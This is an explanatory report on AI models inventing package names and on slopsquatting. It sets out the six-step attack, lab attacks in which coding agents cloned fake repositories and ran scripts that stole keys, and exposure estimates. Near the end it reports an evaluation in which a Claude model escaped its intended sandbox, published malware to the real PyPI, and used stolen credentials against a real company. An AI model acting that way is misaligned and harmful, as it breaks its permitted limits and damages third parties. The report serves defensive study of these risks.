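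Other features of the method may have raised the rates. For the third question, the instructions required the answer to begin with a package name, so a model had to give one even when the task needed none. Models may also have listed modules that come with the programming language. Python's `os` and `json`, for example, are not on PyPI because every Python installation includes them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies counted such modules as invented. In its tests of small models, counting them as invented would have raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

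### The 2026 models and two ways of counting

In April 2026, an independent researcher put the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the results, and its fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures.

Churilov took the names from installation commands and import statements in the models' answers, rather than asking the models for lists of packages, and removed imports known to belong to a real package under another name. Churilov then checked each remaining name against the live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if every check agreed. A name counted as invented if the package did not exist when the model named it, even if someone registered it a month later.

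The study gives two rates for each model: the share of all package mentions that are invented, and the share of all answers that contain at least one invented name. These rates can rank models differently. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests. Model A answers all of them and mentions 100 packages, inventing four, each in a different answer. Model B returns no code for half the requests. In its other 50 answers, it mentions 40 packages and invents two, again in different answers.

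| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names ÷ package mentions | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 2 ÷ 40 = 5% |
| Answers with an invented name ÷ all answers | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% |

A larger share of the packages that model B names are invented, but it names so few that its users see fewer invented ones. Like model B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini invents often when it names a package, with the highest rate per mention. It still has the lowest rate per answer, because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests. The last column below excludes answers without usable code.

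| Model | Share of mentions | Share of all answers | Answers without usable code | Share of answers with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini was run at its minimum reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better in normal use. The differences in rate per mention among the bottom three models are small enough to be due to chance.

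### Have models improved since 2024?

Measured by share of mentions, the five models invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024. Churilov compares the lowest rate among the five, 3.63%, with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, which covers only Python. Including JavaScript raises GPT-4 Turbo's rate to about 3.8%, which hardly changes the comparison.

The clearest change is among open models. In 2024 they invented package names four times as often as commercial models, but DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has a rate close to those of Gemini and GPT. However, DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than the open models in the earlier study, so its rate is weak evidence about the small models that people run on their own computers.

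Two of the older study's patterns have reversed, and both reversals suggest that the methods differ too much for a close comparison. In 2024, models invented package names more often in JavaScript (21.3% of mentions) than in Python (15.8%). All five newer models invented them more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are less uniform. However, the list used to recognise correct imports covers only about 1,157 common names, so a correct import is still counted as an invention if its module and package names differ and it isn't on the list. This error mostly affects Python, because JavaScript programs normally import a package under the name they install it by.

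The effect of request type also reversed. For 15 of the 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in Python, the rate of invented package names was higher on Stack Overflow questions than on requests written from package descriptions. In 2026, the rate was lower on Stack Overflow questions for every model. A likely reason is that many Stack Overflow questions need no package. A model that must name one anyway will often name something doubtful, while a model that only has to answer the question can leave packages out.

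Some of the newer models may also have trained on the requests, which have been public since January 2025. That would make their measured rates too low. All five models now have successors, so the rates may not hold for the models people use today.

### Why the earlier figures were too high

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models had invented. Articles that give these numbers are quoting results that the author has withdrawn. The corrections removed 1,592 of 7,955 supposed inventions, or 20%:

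| Reason for removal | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Correct import of a real package with a different name | 906 |
| Text that the registry would not accept as a name | 305 |
| Package that existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Uncertain cases and others | 82 |

More than half the errors were of the cv2 kind. The third row comes from the earlier versions checking names against package lists from 2025, which made packages published between then and April 2026 appear invented.

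The list of shared names shrank to 104 for the same reasons. The figure of 127 was also a miscount, because the old method gives 139 names on the stored data. Of the 35 names removed, 26 were correct imports and five belonged to packages that already existed.

None of the supposedly invented package names in the earlier versions was a standard-library module, so the problem that Djire and colleagues identified did not affect them.

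### Names that come back

An attacker can't do much with a name that a model invents once and never again. To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times, using four of the models. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. If every invented name had about the same chance of returning, most would have come back in only some of the runs, so the split suggests that some inventions are accidents of sampling while others are names the model nearly always gives for that request.

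The 43% may be somewhat too high. In the main experiment, open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the questions about packages at 0.01, where a model almost always picks its most probable token. If the repeat test used the same settings, a model asked the same question ten times would have given almost the same answer each time.

Models often invent package names even when they always choose the most probable token. When Djire and colleagues ran small models this way, the average rate fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%. High temperatures raise the rate. GPT-3.5's reached 31.8% at the highest setting, and the open models that Spracklen and colleagues tested at their highest settings named more invented packages than real ones.

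Models often have some ability to tell real package names from invented ones. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, three answered with more than 75% accuracy. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to call every name valid. *Broken by Default* found something similar with insecure code.

Most invented package names are rare, but a small group shared by different companies' models makes up much of the total. In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. In the newer data, the 104 names that all five models invented made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%.

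Of the 104 names, 88 are for PyPI and 16 for npm. Not all of them would be useful to an attacker. Four of the npm names, for instance, start with `@ember/`, and only the makers of the web framework Ember can publish under that prefix.

### Where the names come from

The name of a nonexistent package may still appear in a model's training data in some other role. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation are one source, because they often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. A model trained on thousands of files containing `import cv2` might write `pip install cv2`, and pip would then try to download whatever anyone has published under that name. Companies train their models on much the same public text, so this would also explain why different models make the same mistake.

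Naming conventions are another likely source. The Ember names follow npm's usual pattern of a prefix and a package name. Code really does import modules with those names, but they come inside Ember's main package and can't be installed separately. In another example from the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded several packages from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. In shortened form:

```javascript
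require('@opentelemetry/sdk-metrics');                 // exists
require('@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger');       // invented
require('@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http');  // exists
```

The project has 170 packages under this prefix, many with names built from the same few parts. A model that writes one token at a time can combine those parts into a new name in which each token is probable, and nothing in the process checks whether that name is in the registry.

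Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the distinct package names that models invented for Python belonged to real JavaScript packages. The eight other registries they checked accounted for less than 1% in total. They also expected many of the names to be those of deleted packages, since old code would still mention them, but only 133 of the 76,489 names were on their list of packages removed from PyPI.

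Spelling mistakes explain only some of the names. In the 2024 data, 13% of the names invented for Python were within two single-character changes of a real package, and almost half were at least six changes away. The 104 shared names from 2026 are closer to real ones. Fifty-four differ from a registered package by one character, and they account for most of the group's mentions. But PyPI alone has about 857,000 packages, so a short name may be close to one of them by chance. Eighty-one of the 104 names are within two changes of a registered package, which is why Churilov counted only those one change away.

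Models are also more likely to invent package names when the subject is unfamiliar. All 16 models in the 2024 study had higher rates for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year, which Spracklen and colleagues attributed partly to the models' training cut-offs. On the same requests, the newer models had a combined rate of 5.4% for packages popular in 2023 and 4.8% for older ones. Training cut-offs can't explain this difference, because a 2026 model's training data extends well past 2023. The packages that became popular in 2023 may be less well known, so that even current training data contains fewer examples of them.

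### Small models

Programmers who run a model on their own computer usually choose a small one. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 requests in each of four languages. The requests asked for a list of useful packages, not code. Depending on the model, between 16% and 48% of the names were invented, after the researchers removed standard-library modules from the count.

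Three of the model families came in two sizes, and in each the larger model invented far fewer names:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39.2% (1.3B) | 20.9% (6.7B) |
| Gemma 3 | 38.2% (1B) | 18.4% (4B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47.9% (1.5B) | 27.6% (3B) |

Larger models do not always invent package names less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 2024 study, the smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest Python rate of any open model but a higher JavaScript rate than the larger DeepSeek models.

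The rate of invented names also depends on the length of the answer. The smallest Qwen model produced more than 100,000 names, many of them in very long lists, and the long lists contained a higher proportion of inventions. Its rate was 48% across all names, but 30% when averaged over requests, so that a long list counts no more than a short one. Spracklen and colleagues also found higher rates in models that named a wider variety of packages. Requesting a set number of suggestions can cause the same problem. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), another study of invented packages, includes a template that requests five libraries for a task, whether or not five exist.

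Djire and colleagues found that the eight models invented package names at average rates of 22% for Python, 23% for JavaScript, 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust. The Python and JavaScript rates are almost equal. JavaScript was worse in 2024 and Python was worse in 2026, so there is little basis for calling either language riskier. Ruby and Rust have smaller registries and probably less public code for a model to learn from.

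### A Rust study with a different measure

A much-quoted rate for Rust would be misleading beside the others because much of it doesn't come from invented packages. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) extracted 48,494 references to crates (Rust's packages) from code by six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and found no matching crate for 22.2% of them. That is more than four times the highest rate in the table of 2026 models.

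About 45% of the unmatched names were modules that already exist, mostly in Rust's standard library. The most frequent was `thread`, which a program can use without installing anything if it gives the module's full path. The code gave the wrong path. The ten most frequent names also include `tu32`, `thashset` and `ttcplistener`, which are the Rust types u32, HashSet and TcpListener with an extra "t" at the start. The "t" is probably left over from `\t`, the code for a tab, which would make these names extraction errors rather than errors in the models' code.

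Zheng and colleagues also report that model size makes no difference. Six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all had rates between 19% and 22%. If nearly half the count reflects how a model writes paths, this is weak evidence about whether larger models invent fewer crates. When Djire and colleagues asked for package names directly, the larger model of each pair did better in Rust too.

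An invented crate name in code is also less immediately dangerous than an invented name in an installation command, because Rust downloads a crate only if the project's configuration file lists it.

### Requests that contain a false name

A user can introduce an invented package name, perhaps by misremembering a library. Djire and colleagues tested the extreme case, with requests that deliberately included made-up package names. The share of invented names in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. The models may have copied some of these names from the requests rather than inventing them.

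Vaguer requests can also lead models to invent package names. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, wrote 300 Python requests for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and gave it a second attempt whenever their detector flagged a package. On routine tasks such as data processing, the model still failed after the second attempt for 0% to 10% of requests. On requests designed to provoke an invention, such as asking for the newest and most capable library for some purpose, it failed for 40% to 73%.

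These failures include more than invented names. Half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, and the detector flagged them because their listings looked suspicious, for example because they had few maintainers. Some are close to the names of well-known projects. For instance, the module `skimage` belongs to the package scikit-image, but PyPI also has a separate package called skimage. A registry lookup would accept that name, although the separate package is probably not what the programmer wanted.

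### Agents that can look things up

In all these measurements, the model had to answer from memory. A coding agent can search the web, query a registry, or try to install the package and read the error message, so the rates don't measure how often agents invent package names.

Park compared models with coding agents in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro. Park first gave 100 web-development tasks to models from early 2025. Each task combined several specialised subjects and called for the latest libraries. Most answers contained no invented packages, but some contained two to four. Park then gave coding agents the ten tasks on which the models did worst. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models had. The coding application Cursor, with added tools for web search and current documentation, invented even fewer, but still some.

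The size of the improvement is uncertain. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them. Bad results are partly chance, so the same models would probably have done better on a second try too. There are also signs that the counts are too high. The supposed invention in the report's printed example, `opentelemetry`, is the correct module name for the package opentelemetry-api. Another name that Park describes as an agent's invention also appears in the report's own chart of task topics, so it may have come from the request.

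Cursor still invented some package names even with added tools for planning and for searching the web and documentation. None of these tools was a dedicated PyPI lookup, so the remaining errors don't show that registry checks fail. According to Park, some of the wrong names arose when the agent found a JavaScript tool in its search results and assumed that a Python package of the same name existed.

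*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) tested attacks on three agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, and measured how often they ran an installation command for an invented package. Without an attack, the rate stayed below 3.5% in every setting. That is no higher than the rates for models answering from memory, but the tasks and measures differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools helped.

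An agent that tries to install a package with an invented name usually gets an error and can try another package, so the invented name may never reach the finished program.

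## How does an invented package name become an attack?

An installation command with an invented package name normally fails. Once someone publishes a package under that name, the same command succeeds, and the publisher decides what code runs.

### From a name to running code

Churilov sets out the attack in six steps, following the threat model (a description of what an attacker wants and can do) of Spracklen and colleagues:

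1. The attacker gives programming requests to one or more models and notes the nonexistent packages they name.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
3. Later, a programmer gives a similar request to the same model or a related one.
4. The model writes code or an installation command containing the name.
5. The programmer's installer fetches the attacker's package from the registry.
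6. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

The attacker never contacts the victim and doesn't need to influence the model, whereas data poisoning requires control of some training data. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The main expense is querying models to collect the invented names. Churilov estimates that almost 200,000 answers cost about $1,160.

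An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so malicious code can run before the programmer starts the finished program. *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's post for the security company Aikido, describes scripts that collect access keys from the computer and send them to the attacker. Some packages pass a simple scan because they download the harmful part from another server during installation.

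The attack can fail because the model doesn't repeat the invented name, the programmer notices it, or the registry refuses it. When Churilov sent an earlier list of shared invented names to PyPI's security team, the team replied that 41 of the more than 100 Python names could still be registered under its rules. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

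### Slopsquatting and two older attacks

Attackers exploited wrong package names long before models wrote code. Typosquatting relies on a person's typing mistake. In 2017, an attacker published `crossenv` on npm to catch people who meant to install the popular package `cross-env`. According to Durnas, npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. That rule can't stop an attacker from registering an invented name that resembles no real package.

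Dependency confusion works when an installer fetches a package from the wrong registry. Suppose a company keeps a package called `acme-utils`, version 1.2.0, in a private registry, and an attacker publishes an `acme-utils` version 99.0.0 on npm. An installer that checks both registries and selects the higher version number will install the attacker's package. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan reported using this method to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

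Slopsquatting relies on a model's mistake. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025, from "slop", a slang term for careless AI output. It came up in a conversation about registries' logs of requests for packages that don't exist. Those logs would be as useful to attackers as to defenders because they would show which invented names people try to install.

The categories can overlap. A model may invent a name that is one letter away from a real package, or one that happens to match a company's private package.

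### Harmless packages under invented names

In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. No such package existed. The name belongs to a command that comes with the package `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

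This showed that a package with a wrong but plausible name can attract many installations, but not how many of them came from a model's advice. Someone who knows the command could easily guess that the package has the same name, and Alibaba's instructions would have misled readers who never used a model.

Durnas also describes an invented name that spread without anyone planning it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered `react-codeshift` on npm. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The merged name first appeared in a single commit containing 47 model-written "skills", files of instructions that coding agents follow. Other people copied the files, and by the time Eriksen found the name, it was in 237 repositories (online project folders) and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese.

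Eriksen's package then received a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but security companies also download packages automatically to scan them, so such a small number is weak evidence. The 237 repositories are better evidence. A model had to make the mistake only once, and copying then spread it to other repositories. An attacker could therefore find such names by searching public code for missing packages, without prompting a model.

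### Invented repositories and skills

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) carried out complete attacks in the laboratory, using invented repository addresses instead of package names. They call the method adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting.

A GitHub repository's address consists of its owner's username and the project's name, but programmers often remember only the project's name. Someone who wants librepods, a program that makes AirPods work with non-Apple devices, may tell an agent to "clone librepods" (copy the project to the computer). The real address is `kavishdevar/librepods`, but models often guess `librepods/librepods`, and nobody had registered the username `librepods`.

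The researchers first asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. For ten popular repositories created in 2025, the models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers. For five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, the rate was 0.9%. The models' training data probably included the older projects but not the newer ones.

Most of the wrong answers would be useless to an attacker, because they named an existing owner or a placeholder such as `username`. But 27% of all answers about the newer repositories gave an owner name that an attacker could register. Many of these used the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker could predict them without testing any model.

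For the full attack, the researchers registered `librepods` and published a repository there. Its instructions recommended running a script that supposedly checked the setup but actually searched the computer for access keys and sent them to the researchers, who had planted fake keys for it to find. They gave the request to six coding assistants, 20 times each:

| Assistant | Cloned the false repository | Ran the script successfully |
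|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor, command-line version | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 |

None of the assistants refused because of the script's contents. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the attacker's instructions only after a second, ordinary request, such as a question about how to run the project.

Whether the agent searched the web mattered most. In one set of tests with the command-line version of Cursor, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched first, compared with 0.9% when it didn't. Small changes in wording affected whether agents searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone librepods" but did so in 80% of runs when asked to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs for the first request and 10% for the second.

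Spira and colleagues also tested skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose users install skills by name from a marketplace called ClawHub. When asked to install "skill vetter", OpenClaw tried to install `vetter` in 38 of 40 attempts across four models, and never the real `skill-vetter`. The models seem to treat the word "skill" as filler because ClawHub's installation guide repeats it so often. Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 attempts led to a name that an attacker could register.

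The researchers picked skills with names likely to cause trouble, so the 91% does not describe the whole marketplace. Librepods was also a favourable target, since five of the six models gave the same wrong address in at least 76% of answers. The rates do not apply to packages either, because the user in these tests left out half of the address and the model had to supply it, whereas a package on PyPI has a single name that code and tutorials repeat in full. The second half of the attack does apply to packages, since an agent that has fetched a project may follow the project's instructions without questioning where they came from.

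### Malicious packages in public registries

Showing that slopsquatting harmed someone would require evidence that a model invented the name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that a victim installed it because a model suggested it. The first is hard to establish once the package exists, because the model may have taken the name from a search or from its training data.

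An AI model could produce the name of the malicious npm package `unused-imports` by shortening `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a tool that finds unneeded lines in code. Programmers who install the malicious package probably want that tool. npm has taken over the name for security reasons, yet it was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Aikido suspects slopsquatting, but Durnas says the company can't prove what the attackers intended. A person could also have shortened the real name this way.

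Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. The packages had plausible names and installed software for stealing data and controlling the computer remotely. Their code ran when a program imported them, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it. A plausible name isn't evidence that a model invented it, although the headline links the campaign to AI hallucinations.

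A campaign called PromptMink did reach a project through a coding agent, though by another route. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report for the security company ReversingLabs, attributes it to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. The attackers published useful-looking cryptocurrency packages with persuasive descriptions. These packages contained no malicious code themselves but depended on others that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the harmful packages, the attackers published a replacement the same day and left the cryptocurrency packages in place. Over seven months they released more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

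On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added one of the bait packages, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, to a cryptocurrency trading program. The package had existed for months, so no model had to invent its name. Pezo suspects the attackers wrote the packages' descriptions to appeal to coding agents. The commit alone can't show whether Claude or the human programmer chose the package.

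*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes a closer match. A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The engineer looked up the source, found a repository a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install the package. Churchill writes that the agent had invented the name and that an attacker had already registered it. If this is right, the attack got as far as the fourth step. But the account is second-hand, and it is hard to know whether the agent invented the name, because the package already existed when the agent recommended it.

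Churilov's data contain a better-documented case. In April 2026, at least one of the five tested models named an npm package that did not exist. Someone later published malware under that name, and npm removed it. The order of events is clear, but it doesn't show whether the attacker chose the name because models invent it, or whether anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

| Case | Model invented the name first | Package was malicious | Model's suggestion led to installation |
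|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes | No | Probably |
| `react-codeshift` | Almost certainly | No | Probably |
| npm package in Churilov's data | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| `unused-imports` | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Nearly 800 npm packages | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| PromptMink | No | Yes | Apparently |
| Softjourn | Reportedly | Reportedly | No |

None of these cases has a clear yes in all three columns. Every step of the attack has happened somewhere, but there is no publicly confirmed victim of the whole sequence yet. Such victims may exist, since a programmer who installs a malicious package has little reason to record where the name came from.

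### Do people register the names that models invent?

On 30 April 2026, Churilov mistakenly put the list of names that all five models had invented in a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. The other invented names remained private, so Churilov could test whether publishing names helps attackers. If attackers were using the list, people should have registered more of the published names than of the private ones.

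In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. These included 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. Before checking the registries, Churilov had also planned a fairer comparison between published names and similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. In that comparison, people registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

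Publication had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have missed a meaningful one. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. With a starting rate of about 1%, an increase of two points would triple registrations and still fall inside the interval. The list may also have reached few people, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads.

Registering a name is also not in itself an attack. Of the 25 packages, one had carried malware, one was empty, and one was a placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22. Security researchers and companies register invented names to keep attackers from using them, as Eriksen did. Programmers may also have thought of the same names for new projects. The study does not measure how often people register equally plausible names that no model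 has invented, so it cannot show whether models' inventions attract registrations at all.

A package that a model wrongly recommends can be older than the model. *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files, although the right package is `tabula-py`. `tabula` is a harmless tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012.

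Churilov also found that at least 23 packages the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests, which the registries had since removed. npm had put its own placeholders under 13 of the names, which keeps outsiders from publishing there. The other ten packages were on PyPI and no longer exist. Churilov considers such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after the malware is gone.

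### A rough estimate of exposure

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model names an invented package that someone has since registered. Let mᵢ be the share of all package mentions that use the invented name i, and let rᵢ be 1 if someone has registered that name and 0 if not. The exposure is the sum over all invented names:

Σ mᵢ rᵢ

The invented names together make up about 4% of mentions, and about 1.1% of them had a registered package after six months. Multiplying the two gives

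0.04 × 0.011 = 0.00044

or about one mention in 2,300.

The multiplication is valid only if how often models invent a name is independent of whether someone registers it. The two would be correlated if attackers sensibly registered the most common names first. The 104 names that all five models invented account for 42% of the invented mentions. If attackers held all of them, the exposure from these names alone would be 0.04 × 0.42, about 1.7%, or one mention in 60. That is an upper limit, because registries would refuse some of the names.

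Attackers had not done this by November 2026, when only one of the 104 names had a package. Calculating the exposure separately for the 104 common names and the rest gives nearly the same result as the simple multiplication, but one more registration among the common names would noticeably change the separate calculation.

The exposure to malware is lower. Only one of the 25 registered packages is known to have been malicious, so about one mention in 57,000 is of a malicious package. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, the rate would be about one in 2,500. At these rates, a large company whose models name a million packages would get between about 18 and 400 mentions of a malicious package.

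A package that a model mentions may never be installed, because a programmer may recognise the mistake, and an agent may look the name up or never run the code. The 4% also comes from models answering from memory. The 1.1% is the total after six months, so exposure was lower at the start of that period. Exposure could keep growing for as long as people use the same models and new packages appear under the invented names.

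### Names in documents that agents trust

Models can invent web addresses as well as packages. An agent that follows an invented address normally gets an error, but anyone who registers the domain can put instructions or software there. Spira and colleagues list websites among the possible targets of HalluSquatting, although they tested only repositories and skills.

An agent can also reach an unclaimed name without inventing it. Many companies now publish llms.txt, a plain-text guide to their website for AI systems. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes an August 2026 study of these files. Researchers checked 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Possible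 reasons include typos, renamed packages and documentation written by a model.

The researchers registered a few of the missing names and published test packages that contacted their server when run. The first response from inside a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) identifies the researchers as members of an Israeli startup that has not yet launched publicly.

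A Japanese report by 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, names one of them, Alon Hertz, and says the 120 sites contained more than 237 unclaimed names. These included abandoned addresses at web-hosting companies, which a new customer could take over. In Hertz's tests, some agents found the documentation themselves when a task mentioned only the company's name, then installed the missing package.

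In these attacks, the package name appears in the company's official documentation and the model doesn't have to invent it, so an agent that copies the name exactly is still at risk. Improving models' memory for package names would therefore not prevent these attacks.

One of the names already had a malicious package. Clerk, a company that provides login systems, told agents in its documentation to run a command with npx. This tool looks for the command on the computer and, if it isn't there, downloads the npm package of the same name. The command came with the package `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, but someone else had registered a package under the command's name. Clerk has since changed its documentation to name the right package.

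The package appears to be `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), the package's entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, records that the package contained no working code and, when installed, sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server. The entry classifies it as a reconnaissance probe. Researchers use similar packages to find out who installs them, so this behaviour doesn't show whether a criminal published it.

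An AI model has also registered a missing package name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers. The model found setup instructions for new employees that included installing a Python package that did not exist, and it published a malicious package under that name. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the package went to the real PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen there to get further into that company's systems.

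## How much of this reaches software in use?

Benchmarks grade whatever a model writes, but in a real project the programmer may reject the code, a test may fail, or a reviewer may ask for changes before anyone uses the program. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 logged sessions between programmers and coding agents. About 59% of the lines the agents wrote ended up in a commit, and the programmers deleted most of the rest. People discard code for many reasons, so this doesn't show whether insecure lines were more likely to be discarded.

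### CVEs traced to AI-written code

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology start from the other end, with vulnerabilities that someone has already found in released software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists those that AI-written code introduced. The project's software works backwards from each published report:

1. It looks for the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
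2. It uses Git's "blame" function, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from.
3. It checks that earlier commit for signs of a coding tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one really caused the vulnerability.

For example, the project links CVE-2026-22171, a vulnerability in OpenClaw, to Claude Code. When OpenClaw downloaded a file from the chat service Feishu, it put an identifier received from outside directly into the path of a temporary file. This is a path traversal flaw like the one in `read_report`, but it lets an attacker write files instead of reading them.

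Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The latest available total is 78 cases from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, of which 43 were of high or critical severity.

The project had scanned 46,831 reports by then, so the 78 cases are about 0.17% of them. But it can't trace a report without a fix, and it had a fix for only 24% of them. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 reports with a fix.

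The 0.7% figure covers only cases where the AI tool left a trace, so it does not measure the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written. Claude Code tops the list mainly because it always signs its commits, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Some programmers also remove the signatures. OpenClaw relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 security advisories, but Zhao's project could confirm only about 20 cases there.

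Hanqing Zhao estimates the true number of vulnerabilities from AI-generated code at 400 to 700 across open-source software, five to ten times the number detected. The estimate is a judgement based on projects such as OpenClaw, and it excludes unpublished vulnerabilities.

### Why the monthly count rises

If programmers commit twice as much AI-written code and each line is as risky as before, the number of cases should eventually double. Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in February 2026, according to Hanqing Zhao, and its share was growing. The number of cases could therefore have risen from six to 35 whether AI-written code was becoming safer, becoming more dangerous or staying equally risky.

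A single project can also account for a large share of the total. OpenClaw had about 20 of the 74 cases confirmed by 20 March, more than a quarter.

People are also finding and publishing more vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the longer-term growth to closer inspection of projects that people had largely ignored. More searching would uncover more flaws in AI-written code even if programmers stopped adding such code.

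### Comparing code by agents and people

To estimate risk per line, researchers need to know how many lines agents and people each wrote and how many flaws each group introduced. Three studies from 2026 compare the two groups in public projects, and each identifies AI-written code differently.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a dataset of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) labelled with the agent that opened them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) searched the author names, email addresses and signatures of merged commits in 182 projects. Baumann and colleagues had the most detailed records, because the programmers in their study had installed a tool that logs which lines an agent wrote.

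| Study | Period | Measure | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025 | Pull requests with an insecure pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Findings per changed line, relative to human code | 1.14 | 1 |
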